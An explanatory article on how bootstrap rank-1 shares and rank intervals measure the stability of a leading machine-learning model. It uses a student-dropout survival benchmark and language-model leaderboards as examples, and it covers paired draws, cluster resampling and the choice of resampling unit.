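# Bootstrap rank-1 shares and rank intervals in machine-learning model comparisons: what they show about a leading model

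## Background: test scores, sampling error and the bootstrap

Researchers usually compare machine-learning models by running them all on one test set, a collection of cases that have known answers and were not used in training. The model with the best overall score is the leader, but its position depends partly on which cases ended up in the test set. The bootstrap is a common way to gauge this dependence. Researchers draw cases from the test set at random, allowing repeats, then score and rank the models again on the drawn cases. They repeat this a few hundred or a few thousand times. A model's rank-1 share is the fraction of these resamples in which it comes first.

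*A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026) compared fourteen models that predict if and when a student will withdraw from a course at the Open University in Britain. Nine of the models use only students' backgrounds and what they did in the first four weeks. The leader among those nine was a random survival forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It stayed first in 90% of resamples on one metric and in 64% on another. These percentages are not the probability that the forest is the best model, for reasons that depend on what a test score measures.

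### The score matrix

A unit is what a researcher draws when resampling, such as an exam question or a patient. In the dropout benchmark, the unit is an enrollment, which is one student taking one run of a module. Da Silva and colleagues had 32,593 enrollments and kept 9,778 for testing.

The score matrix is a table with one row per unit and one column per model. In the invented example below, three models answer eight questions, and 1 marks a correct answer.

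| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Overall score** | **0.750** | **0.625** | **0.500** |

The overall score boils a column down to one number, here its average, and model A is the leader.

In the dropout benchmark, the integrated Brier score is nearly an average of this kind, but time-dependent concordance is not. The integrated Brier score takes the squared gap between a student's predicted probability of still being enrolled and what happened, and averages it over students and weeks, with weights that correct for records that break off early. Lower scores are better. Time-dependent concordance, for which higher is better, is the probability that a student who drops out earlier had a higher predicted risk than one who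 drops out later or never. It is defined on pairs of students, so a single enrollment has no concordance value. For such a metric, the cells of the matrix hold each model's stored predictions, and the overall score is computed from the whole column and the true outcomes.

### Sampling variance and the standard error

If the test had used eight other questions on the same subject, model A would probably not have scored exactly 0.75 again, and model B might have beaten it.

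To quantify this, statisticians treat the test set as a random sample from a larger population of units, which they don't need to list. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines that a test's questions come from an infinite, unseen pool, and defines a model's true score as its average over the whole pool. Sampling variance is how much a score would vary if researchers had drawn different units from the same population and left the models unchanged. Its square root is the standard error.

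The standard error of an average over n independent units is √(Var(s)/n), where Var(s) is the variance of the scores on single units. When every answer is either right or wrong, this equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers. For model A that gives about 0.15, which is more than its lead of 0.125 over model B. Real test sets can also be small enough for this to be a problem. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of them. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. Because of the square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many units.

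All this, including the resampling of units, assumes that one cares about the wider pool they come from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on exactly the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider set of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the latter has to allow for the choice of questions. If only the eight questions above mattered, and each model always gave the same answers, A would be better than B and there would be nothing to estimate.

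### The bootstrap

The direct way to measure sampling variance would be to collect thousands of fresh test sets and watch the score move. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing them from the sample already in hand. For a test set of n units, the procedure goes like this:

1. Draw n units from the test set at random with replacement, so that each unit has a chance of 1/n at every draw and can come up more than once.
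2. Recompute the overall score on the drawn units.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep every recomputed score.
4. Sort those scores and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The range between the two percentiles is the 95% percentile interval. The standard deviation of the recomputed scores estimates the standard error.

One resample of the eight questions might contain questions 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7 and 8. Question 7, the only one that B got right and A got wrong, counts three times, and questions 4 and 6 are missing. Model A's score drops to 0.50 and model B's rises to 0.75.

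Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for plain averages, where the formula above is enough. It is more useful for ranks and for metrics like concordance, which have no formula that simple. Da Silva and colleagues applied it to four of their nine early-window models, resampling the test enrollments 200 times. They used stored predictions and did not refit the models. In the table, Neural-MTLR and DeepSurv are neural networks, and the Cox model is the classical regression for time-to-event data.

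| Model | Integrated Brier score | 95% interval | Concordance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random survival forest | 0.1118 | 0.109–0.115 | 0.6735 | 0.663–0.684 |
| Neural-MTLR | 0.1131 | 0.109–0.117 | 0.6569 | 0.647–0.668 |
| DeepSurv | 0.1145 | 0.111–0.118 | 0.6619 | 0.651–0.673 |
| Cox model | 0.1176 | 0.114–0.121 | 0.6512 | 0.640–0.663 |

Two hundred resamples is few, because only about five recomputed scores lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 1,000 for rough work and 10,000 or more where accuracy matters. More resamples reduce the randomness of the resampling but add no information about the population.

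The "95%" in the table refers to coverage, the proportion of intervals that would contain the true score if one repeated the whole exercise many times with a new test set each time. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that coverage has no meaning for a single interval. The range 0.663 to 0.684 either contains the forest's true concordance or it doesn't. Researchers can use simulation to check whether a method's 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time. A method undercovers if its intervals contain the truth less often than that, because they are too narrow or in the wrong place. Intervals that are wider than necessary overcover, which is safer but less informative.

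The bootstrap's performance here depends on the assumption that the observed units can stand in for the population. The researcher draws from the test set as though the population consisted only of copies of the test units. Efron (2003), in *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap*, calls this the plug-in principle and describes it as the only inference step in the method. He says it can be trusted "pretty far".

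The bootstrap is most likely to go wrong when there are few units. Hesterberg shows that the bootstrap standard error of an average is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of units. The shortfall is about 6% with eight questions and negligible with 9,778 enrollments. Small test sets are a bigger problem when the outcome is rare. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, in a population where one case in ten was positive. With 30 to 100 test cases, the coverage of nominal 95% percentile intervals rarely reached even 90%.

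The bootstrap can mislead even when the sample is large. Efron bootstrapped a measure of how widely the bulk of 444 standardized drug effects spread, using data from 1,391 HIV genomes. The original value was 1.20, but 43 of 50 resamples gave a higher value, and the average over all 50 was 1.37. The spread grew because the estimates were already noisy and each resample added more noise. The example is relevant here because a ranking of models also depends on how several noisy numbers lie relative to each other.

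The bootstrap has another limit that more resampling cannot remove. Hesterberg points out that the recomputed scores scatter around the observed score, not the true one. If model A leads because the chosen questions happened to favor it, the recomputed leads will scatter around that chance lead.

### Comparing two models

When models A and B have answered the same questions, subtracting B's result from A's on each question gives the paired difference. Here it is +1 on questions 5 and 6, −1 on question 7 and 0 on the other five, so its average is 0.125.

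Pairing two models' scores by question usually makes the estimated gap between them more precise, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* uses the example of a ten-point gap between A and B, which is stronger evidence of a difference if both sat the same exam than if A sat this year's and B last year's. A hard exam lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect. The variance of the gap is Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where the covariance is usually positive. Miller gives an example of two fictional language models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Without pairing, the 2.5-point gap has a standard error of about 1.0 points. With pairing, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores on individual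 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

The separate intervals of those two models, roughly 64.1 to 66.9 and 61.6 to 64.4, still overlap, so checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor way to judge a difference. Da Silva and colleagues cite overlapping Brier-score intervals as a reason not to treat the forest's lead as strict dominance. Their caution is sensible, but supporting it requires the interval of the paired difference.

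The other standard tool is the significance test. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models have the same true score. The one-sided p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a difference at least as large as the observed one in a direction chosen beforehand, such as "A is better". The two-sided p-value also counts differences of that size in the opposite direction, and is usually about twice as large. In the invented matrix, A and B disagree on three of the eight questions, and A wins two of them. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any disagreement, so A wins at least two of the three half the time and the one-sided p-value is 0.5. One model or the other must win at least two, so the two-sided p-value is 1, and A's one-question lead is no evidence that the true scores differ.

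In an example from Hesterberg with a clearer result, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of television on basic cable channels and ten on channels that cost extra, and found averages of 9.21 and 6.87 minutes. Shuffling the channel labels at random produced a gap at least as large as the observed 2.34 minutes about 5 times in 1,000, so the one-sided p-value is 0.005. The shuffled gaps scattered around zero because shuffling simulates the null hypothesis, while the gaps from bootstrapping the same data scattered around 2.34.

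The question "which model is better?" can be about trained models or about the learning algorithms that produce them. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives an example of each. A company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells will ship one trained model, so it needs to know which trained model is better. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter will ship a learning algorithm that keeps learning from each user's mail, so it needs to know which algorithm produces better models. Sampling variance is the main concern in the first case. The second case adds training variance, the variation that another seed, data sample or tuning run would bring, and measuring it requires training more than once. Da Silva and colleagues resampled the predictions of one fitted forest, so their 90% and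 64% bear on whether that forest would outperform those particular rivals on other enrollments in the same modules. These figures do not bear on whether random survival forests are the better method for predicting dropout.

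## How the rank-1 share and the rank interval are computed

The arithmetic of a rank-1 share needs a larger example than the eight questions above, so suppose that models A and B each answer 100 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 68 | 12 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 14 |

Model A gets 80 questions right and model B gets 74, so A leads by six.

### The algorithm

For a score matrix with n units, the procedure is:

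1. Draw n rows of the matrix at random with replacement.
2. Compute every model's overall score from the drawn rows.
3. Rank the models by those scores and record each model's rank.
4. Repeat the first three steps R times.
5. For each model, work out how often it took each rank.

This produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each rank. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call it a rank probability matrix. Its first column holds the rank-1 shares:

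share of model j = (1/R) × Σ w(j, r), summed over the resamples r = 1, …, R

Here w(j, r) is 1 if model j alone has the best score in resample r, 1/q if it is one of q models that tie for the best score, and 0 otherwise. The share is a proxy for a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Xu and colleagues define this quantity as the probability that the model would come first on a fresh draw of the same number of units from the same source.

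In the example, A's lead in a resample is the number of drawn questions that only A got right minus the number that only B got right. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect it. Over many resamples, the lead averages 6, the observed value. The models disagree on 18% of the questions, so the lead's standard deviation is √(100 × (0.18 − 0.06²)) = 4.2. A loses first place if the lead falls more than 6/4.2 = 1.43 standard deviations below its average. About 8% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point, so A's rank-1 share is about 92%.

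The same reasoning works for any two models whose scores are roughly normal across resamples:

share of the leader ≈ Φ(d / SE)

where d is the observed gap, SE is its standard error, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below z. With more than two models there is no formula this short, but the leader's share can never exceed the rate at which it beats any one rival. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generating the next part of a story in several media, gives both numbers. Its leader beat the runner-up in 89.11% of 20,000 resamples and came first in 88.14%. In the remaining 1% or so, the leader beat the runner-up but some third system came first.

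Exact ties are common enough to matter on a test of 100 right-or-wrong questions. A is strictly ahead in about 91% of resamples, level with B in 3% and behind in 6%. Splitting the ties gives A its 92% and keeps the shares of all models adding up to 100%. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2019) instead gives tied algorithms the best rank among those they occupy, so a tie at the top has two winners. A's share would then be 94% and B's 9%. *What Comes Next?* uses average ranks, so two models tied at the top would both have rank 1.5 and neither would have rank 1, which lowers A's share to 91%. The choice of rule makes no practical difference for scores with many decimals, such as concordance over thousands of enrollments, because they hardly ever tie.

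The bootstrap rank interval comes from the same table. Let Q(u) be the smallest rank k such that the model came k-th or better in at least a proportion u of the resamples. The interval runs from Q(α/2) to Q(1 − α/2), where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.20 for an 80% interval. Model A came first in 92% of resamples. This is below the 97.5% needed for a 95% interval to contain only rank 1, but above the 90% needed for an 80% interval. Its 95% rank interval is therefore 1 to 2, while its 80% rank interval contains only rank 1. Wiesenfarth and colleagues use 95% and Xu and colleagues use 80%, so readers need to check the level before comparing rank intervals from different papers.

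### Joint draws and separate draws

The second step of the algorithm computes every model's score from the same drawn rows, which is called a joint draw. A researcher could instead bootstrap each model separately and then compare the models' lists of recomputed scores entry by entry. This would change the rank-1 shares but not the separate intervals for A and B.

In the 100-question example, A's share is about 84% with separate draws and 92% with joint draws. The difference comes from the covariance term in the variance of the gap, Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). Per question, Var(A) is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 and Var(B) is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Both models are right on 68% of questions, compared with 59.2% for independent models with the same scores, so the covariance is 0.088. With joint draws, the variance of the gap is 0.16 + 0.1924 − 0.176 = 0.1764 per question, and the standard error over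 100 questions is 4.2 points. Separate draws omit the covariance term, which raises the variance to 0.3524 and the standard error to 5.9 points, so A's share is Φ(6/5.9), or about 84%.

If the bootstrap draws questions separately for each model, A can get harder questions than B and rank below it for that reason alone, whereas a real test would give both models the same questions.

Joint draws also show why overlapping score intervals can't settle a comparison between two models that took the same test. A's 95% interval is roughly 72% to 88% and B's is 65% to 83%, so they overlap a great deal. Suppose we keep both totals at 80 and 74 and change only which questions the models got right. The intervals stay exactly the same. The shares change a lot:

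| Both right | Only A | Only B | Neither | Standard error of the lead | A's share, joint draws | A's share, separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 2.4 points | 99.9% | 84% |
| 68 | 12 | 6 | 14 | 4.2 points | 92% | 84% |
| 54 | 26 | 20 | 0 | 6.8 points | 81% | 84% |

In the first row, B never gets a question right that A got wrong, so no resample can put B ahead. The paired 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 11 points. In the second row it runs from −2 to 14 points, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would not find a significant difference between the models. The two score intervals look the same in all three rows. Separate draws make the leader look less stable when the models tend to fail on the same units, as they usually do, but the last row shows that this doesn't always happen.

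*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which ranks language models by how reproducible their output is, draws one set of prompts per resample and scores every model on it, because separate resamples would destroy the pairing. Joint draws can fail when the score matrix has gaps. In this paper, one model had results on only three prompts, and 417 of the 10,000 resamples were unusable because they included none of the three.

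Separate draws are correct when there is no pairing to preserve. *RankShift* (2026), a study of rankings in document parsing, applies one resample of pages to both conditions when they share the same pages, and resamples independently when the pages don't overlap. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) calls these designs the synchronous bootstrap and the independent-component bootstrap, respectively. According to that paper, the standard bootstrap captures the dependence between the components of the data well in conventional problems. A benchmark with a few models and thousands of units looks like such a problem.

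### The random error of the share itself

A share comes from a finite number of random resamples, so a second run with another random seed would give a slightly different figure. For a share p from R resamples, the standard error of this Monte Carlo error is √(p(1 − p)/R). In percentage points:

| Resamples | Share of 90% | Share of 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

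A share of 90% from 200 resamples could easily be 87% or 93% on a rerun. Drawing more resamples from the stored results reduces this variation and takes only computing time.

The error matters most when someone compares two shares. Xu and colleagues resampled SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, 5,000 times, drawing fewer than 500 tasks each time because of near-ties. Two models tied for the lead with 79.2% of the tasks solved, and their rank-1 shares were 30.5% and 29.0%. For two shares p₁ and p₂ from the same R resamples, the standard error of the difference is √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/R), or about 1.1 points here. The difference of 1.5 points is therefore no reason to prefer the first model.

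### How the practice spread

Machine-learning researchers have reported shares of this kind since at least 2008. *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions* (Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina, 2008) used larger datasets to follow up a comparison of ten learning methods, *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006). In the 2008 study, random forests had the best average squared error over eleven datasets, just ahead of boosted trees. The bootstrap gave random forests a 33% chance of ranking first and a 35% chance of ranking second, compared with 31% and 21% for boosted trees. The researchers used these figures to support the modest claim that random forests were "marginally better".

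Medical imaging adopted the method because much depends on who wins its competitions, which the field calls challenges. Wiesenfarth and colleagues report that, of 83 challenges with results published in journals, 27% gave only a table of final ranks and none visualized the uncertainty. To change this, they released challengeR, software that applies the challenge's own ranking rule to each resample, typically 1,000 in all. Using the same rule matters because some challenges average each algorithm's scores and then rank the averages, while others rank the algorithms on each case and then average the ranks, and the two methods can produce different winners.

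The software draws the results as a blob plot, with algorithms along one axis and ranks along the other. The area of each blob is proportional to how often the algorithm took that rank. A cross marks the median rank and a line marks the 95% rank interval. Wiesenfarth and colleagues demonstrated the plot on two simulated challenges, each with five algorithms and 50 test cases. In the first, each algorithm's scores came from a separate range, such as 0.9 to 1 for the best and 0.8 to 0.9 for the next, so the order was clear. In the second, all the scores came from one distribution, so any differences were due to chance. Both challenges produced the same final ranking, but their blob plots differ. The first has one blob per algorithm, because every resample gives the same order, while the second has many blobs of similar size.

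Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, applied the method to two public leaderboards for search systems, one for finding short passages and one for finding whole documents. They credit earlier work by Caruana and colleagues for the idea, and liked that it avoids a long list of pairwise significance tests. In each of 1,000 trials they drew as many queries as the leaderboard had, with replacement. The percentages for the top two systems are theirs, and the 95% rank intervals follow from them:

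| System | Came 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage leader | 72.7% | 25.4% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1–2 |
| Passage runner-up | 24.2% | 62.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 1–3 |
| Document leader | 91.2% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 1–2 |
| Document runner-up | 6.8% | 61.7% | 21.1% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1–4 |

Both leaders have a rank interval of 1 to 2, although one came first far more often than the other. Because ranks are whole numbers, the interval leaves out much of the information in the table, and the rank-1 share is more informative near the top of a leaderboard.

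Craswell and colleagues concluded that the leaderboards were stable and that the top-ranked run was "not there by luck". "Stable" is a fair description of the resamples, but the method can't rule out luck, because any luck the leader had with the original queries carries over into every resample.

How stable a leader looks also depends on the size of the test set. In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) followed the challengeR methods to evaluate 19 algorithms that outline organs in CT scans. One of their test sets had 5,160 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital and another had 743 from Basel. They argue that more test scans produce more stable rankings. Under the two-model formula, the standard error of a gap shrinks with the square root of the number of units, so it is about 2.6 times smaller with 5,160 scans than with 743. If the gap and the spread of the scores were the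 same in both sets, a lead that keeps a model first in 75% of resamples of the small set would keep it first in 96% of resamples of the large one. Rank-1 shares from test sets of different sizes therefore can't be used to compare how much better the leaders are. MedNeXt and MedFormer won on the Johns Hopkins scans, while STU-Net and ResEncL won on the Basel scans.

### Subsampling is not the bootstrap

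Some authors check stability by dropping part of the test set at random and ranking the models on what remains. Unlike a bootstrap, this method draws units without replacement, and its results depend heavily on how much is dropped.

Suppose a researcher keeps a fraction f of the n units. If s² is the variance of the scores on single units, the variance of an average over the kept units is about (s²/(fn)) × (1 − f). The factor 1 − f is there because a subsample that contains nearly the whole test set can't differ much from it. The ordinary bootstrap has a variance of about s²/n. Dividing one by the other gives (1 − f)/f:

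| Fraction kept | Variance relative to the bootstrap | Standard deviation relative to the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Keeping half the units gives about the same spread as the bootstrap. Keeping 90% gives a third of that spread, which makes the leader look far more secure than it is. In the 100-question example, A leads by six, and a subsample of 90 questions leaves out ten. A loses its lead only if those ten include at least six more questions that only A answered correctly than questions that only B did, which happens in about one in 10,000 subsamples. A's "retention rate" would therefore be 99.99%, compared with a rank-1 share of 92% when the same data are bootstrapped.

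Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) published figures of this type in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*. They tested 42 language models on their benchmark of 899 questions from 261 specialist fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 53.17%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 49.92%. To check the ranking, they ran what they call a nonparametric bootstrap. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew a random subsample of 50%, 70% or 90% of the questions, keeping the mix of disciplines constant, and ranked the models again.

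They don't state whether a question could come up twice in one subsample, but their results allow a check. If we take the reported 94% at a fraction of 0.5 as given, the two-model formula predicts what the other fractions should give under each method:

| Fraction drawn | Leader stayed first, as reported | Predicted without replacement | Predicted with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | (starting point) | (starting point) |
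| 0.7 | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The middle row is consistent with drawing either with or without replacement. The last row suggests drawing without replacement. With replacement, the leader should have lost about 18 of the 1,000 repetitions, but a reported 100% allows at most five losses. This calculation ignores the other 40 models and the balancing of disciplines, but neither should matter much here.

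If the items were drawn without replacement, 94% is the figure closest to an ordinary rank-1 share, and the 98% and 100% are higher mostly because fewer items were left out. A fraction of 0.5 is about as harsh a test as the standard bootstrap, although Jin and colleagues imply a harsher one when they write that the rankings stay highly stable "even at" that fraction. Their leader still does well by that standard, and they warn against reading anything into gaps of less than about two points.

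### The dropout benchmark

Da Silva and colleagues kept the proportion of withdrawals at 22.7% in both the training and test enrollments, and gave every model the same tuning budget of 24 candidate settings. They resampled the 9,778 test enrollments 200 times, reusing stored predictions, so the procedure is a frozen-model bootstrap.

On time-dependent concordance, the random survival forest ranked first in 90% of resamples and DeepSurv in the other 10%. On the integrated Brier score, the forest ranked first in 64%, Neural-MTLR in 27%, and DeepSurv and the Cox model together in the remaining 9%. Da Silva and colleagues call the forest's lead on concordance "largely stable" and its lead on the Brier score a "directional signal only". They also state that the bootstrap supports the ranking but is not a formal test.

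With 200 resamples, the Monte Carlo standard errors of the forest's two rank-1 shares are 2.1 and 3.4 points, so the 26-point gap between the shares is much larger than resampling noise. The gap comes from the size of the forest's leads over its closest rival, which are about 1.5 standard errors on concordance and about 0.5 on the Brier score if we treat the models' errors as independent.

That calculation needs only the published score intervals, and one can take it further and rebuild all the shares. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. The forest's concordance interval, 0.663 to 0.684, implies a standard error of about 0.0054, and the other intervals work in the same way. Now suppose that the four models' recomputed scores vary independently of each other, each along a normal curve around its observed value. The chance that each model has the best score is then:

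| Metric | Model | Reported share | Share rebuilt from the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Random survival forest | 90% | 92% |
| Concordance | DeepSurv | 10% | 7% |
| Integrated Brier score | Random survival forest | 64% | 64% |
| Integrated Brier score | Neural-MTLR | 27% | 28% |

The match is surprisingly good, and it shouldn't be. All four models predict withdrawal for the same students from the same early-course data. A resample with many students who are hard to predict should hurt all four, so their scores should rise and fall together. Under joint draws this would shrink the standard error of each gap and raise the forest's shares. The next table shows how often the forest would beat its closest rival on each metric, for three values of the correlation between the two models' recomputed scores:

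| Correlation | Forest beats DeepSurv on concordance | Forest beats Neural-MTLR on the integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 76% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | 85% |

Concordance is the more informative of the two. If the correlation were 0.5, as in Miller's example of two language models, the forest should have lost to DeepSurv in three or four of the 200 resamples, but it lost in about 20.

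Most likely, the resamples were separate, with each model scored on its own random draws. Da Silva and colleagues call the procedure enrollment-level resampling and don't say whether the models shared their draws. This is an inference from published numbers, which are rough because the intervals are rounded to three decimals and rest on 200 resamples each. Rounding alone could move the rebuilt Brier share by about three points, which is not enough to turn 98% into 90%. The models' scores could instead be almost uncorrelated across resamples, but that would be strange for models with the same inputs and students. Da Silva and colleagues have put their code and stored model artifacts online, which should show which explanation is right.

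If the resamples were drawn separately for each model, the forest's rank-1 shares of 90% on concordance and 64% on the integrated Brier score are probably too low, and a joint bootstrap of the same predictions would give higher shares. Da Silva and colleagues qualify the 64% figure by noting that the models' intervals overlap, but that overlap would then result from the same loss of pairing as the figure itself.

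The paper also claims, without giving a rank-1 share, that the forest kept its lead under resampling on the Brier scores at weeks 10, 20 and 30, which measure prediction error at those points in the course. At week 10 the forest scored 0.0947 (interval 0.091 to 0.099) and Neural-MTLR scored 0.0954 (0.091 to 0.100). The forest would beat Neural-MTLR in about 59% of resamples if their errors were independent, and in 69% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. The forest has the best score at all three weeks on the full test set, but its lead at week 10 looks less stable than its lead on the integrated score, which the paper calls merely directional.

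## Choosing the unit to resample

Every rank-1 share depends on which unit the researcher chooses to resample. A medical test set may hold ten scans from each patient, so the researcher can draw either scans or patients. A test for language models may hold a hundred questions from each school subject, with each question asked in several wordings, so the researcher can draw subjects, questions or wordings. The same results can give quite different shares depending on this choice.

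These shares estimate different quantities. A bootstrap imitates repeating the evaluation, and the unit to resample is whatever would be new in the repetition. Resampling patients estimates how often the leader would come first with new patients, while resampling scans estimates how often it would come first with new scans of much the same patients. A hospital that plans to use the model on new patients needs the share from resampling patients, however many scans each patient had.

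### Clusters and the design effect

A cluster is a group of results that share a source, such as one patient or one reading passage. Resampling results individually treats each one as separate evidence, which it may not be. If model A happens to be better than model B on the topic of a passage, it may win on all ten questions about that passage, and those wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

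For a ranking, the choice of unit depends on whether the paired differences between models are similar within a cluster. Difficulty that both models share mostly cancels when their scores are subtracted, but any advantage a passage gives one model remains in the difference.

Suppose each cluster has m units, and r is the correlation between the paired differences of two units from the same cluster. The sum of the m differences has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is r times the variance. The variance of the average gap is therefore larger than it would be with independent units by a factor of

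design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes this formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With ten items per person and r = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67. A thousand items from a hundred people then give as much information about the gap as 357 independent items.

The next table shows what happens to a leader that seems to be two standard errors ahead of its only rival when one treats the items as independent:

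| r, with ten items per person | Design effect | Standard error multiplied by | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 2.80 | 1.67 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 2.35 | 80% |
| 1 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 74% |

Similarly, if the questions in the 100-question example came from ten passages with ten questions each, and r were 0.2, model A's share would be about 80% instead of 92%.

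Correlations of this size do occur. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on two popular tests. The clustered errors could be more than three times as large, a design effect above nine. Those figures are for single scores, and clustering can inflate the standard error of a gap between two models by less.

### The cluster bootstrap

A researcher doesn't need to estimate r to allow for it. The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters:

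1. Sort the rows of the score matrix into their J clusters.
2. Draw J clusters at random with replacement.
3. Keep all the rows of each drawn cluster, and repeat them if the cluster came up more than once.
4. Score and rank every model on those rows, then repeat from step 2.

Rows from one cluster enter or leave a resample together, so the spread of the gaps reflects any correlation between them. Drawing rows again inside each chosen cluster would count the noise of individual rows twice, because the cluster's results already contain it.

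Whether to draw clusters depends on more than correlation. According to *GYROval*, Abadie and colleagues showed that the need for clustering depends on how the data came about, including how the researchers sampled them. If a buyer cares only about the subjects in a test, those subjects would stay the same in any repetition, so she should keep all of them in every resample and draw new questions within each subject. If she wants to know about subjects that the test left out, she has to draw subjects.

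### Questions, subjects and prompts in MMLU

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) measured how much the choice of resampling unit matters. They used PromptEval, a public dataset that records how 15 language models answered questions from MMLU under 100 variants of the prompt. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The researchers sampled 100 questions per subject, which gives 570,000 right-or-wrong results for each model.

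Their rank intervals come from tests between pairs of models, not from a bootstrap, but the choice of unit affects both methods through the standard error of the gap. The gap itself, the average difference between two models, is the same however the results are grouped, because every subject has the same number of questions and every question has the same 100 prompts.

| Unit | Number of units | What would be new in a repetition | 95% rank intervals |
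|---|---|---|---|
| One question under one prompt | 570,000 | Nothing realistic | A single rank for each model |
| Subject, averaged over its questions and prompts | 57 | Subjects and their questions | Overlapping, with three models that could be fourth |
| Prompt variant, averaged over all questions | 100 | The wording of the prompt | Much like the first row |

The intervals for subjects are wider than those for prompts because the models' relative strengths vary more from subject to subject than from wording to wording. Neuhof and Benjamini checked whether the smaller number of subjects alone could explain the difference. They repeated the analysis with 57 of the 100 prompt variants, drawn at random, and the results stayed consistent.

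Suppose model A leads model B by two points on average, they disagree on 20% of the results, and A's lead has a standard deviation of eight points across subjects. If the bootstrap resamples the 570,000 results separately, the standard error of the lead is about 0.06 points, and A's rank-1 share is effectively 100%. If it resamples the 57 subjects, the standard error is 8/√57, or about 1.06 points, and the share is 97%. A correlation of only 0.03 between results in the same subject produces this eighteenfold difference in standard error because each subject contains 10,000 results, so m − 1 is 9,999.

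Neuhof and Benjamini also ranked the models within single subjects. In clinical knowledge the models fell into several distinct groups, while in virology they were almost all equivalent. In 27 of MMLU's 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models counted as being in the top three, so those subjects did little to separate the models. The overall order depends mostly on the other 30, and a new set of subjects could easily have a different mix of the two kinds.

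They write that the pooled analysis in the first row "only supports inference for the specific evaluation set". Even that seems too strong, since a fixed set with stored answers leaves nothing to infer. No one would repeat MMLU by collecting 570,000 unrelated question-prompt pairs, so it is hard to say what population the pooled analysis's narrow intervals describe.

The subject and prompt analyses are both valid. Someone choosing a model for subjects beyond the 57 tested needs the subject analysis. The prompt analysis suits someone who will ask the same questions with different wording. A claim about new subjects and new prompts together has to account for variation in both, for example by drawing subjects and prompts separately in each resample and scoring the models on the combinations.

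### Repeated outputs from one prompt

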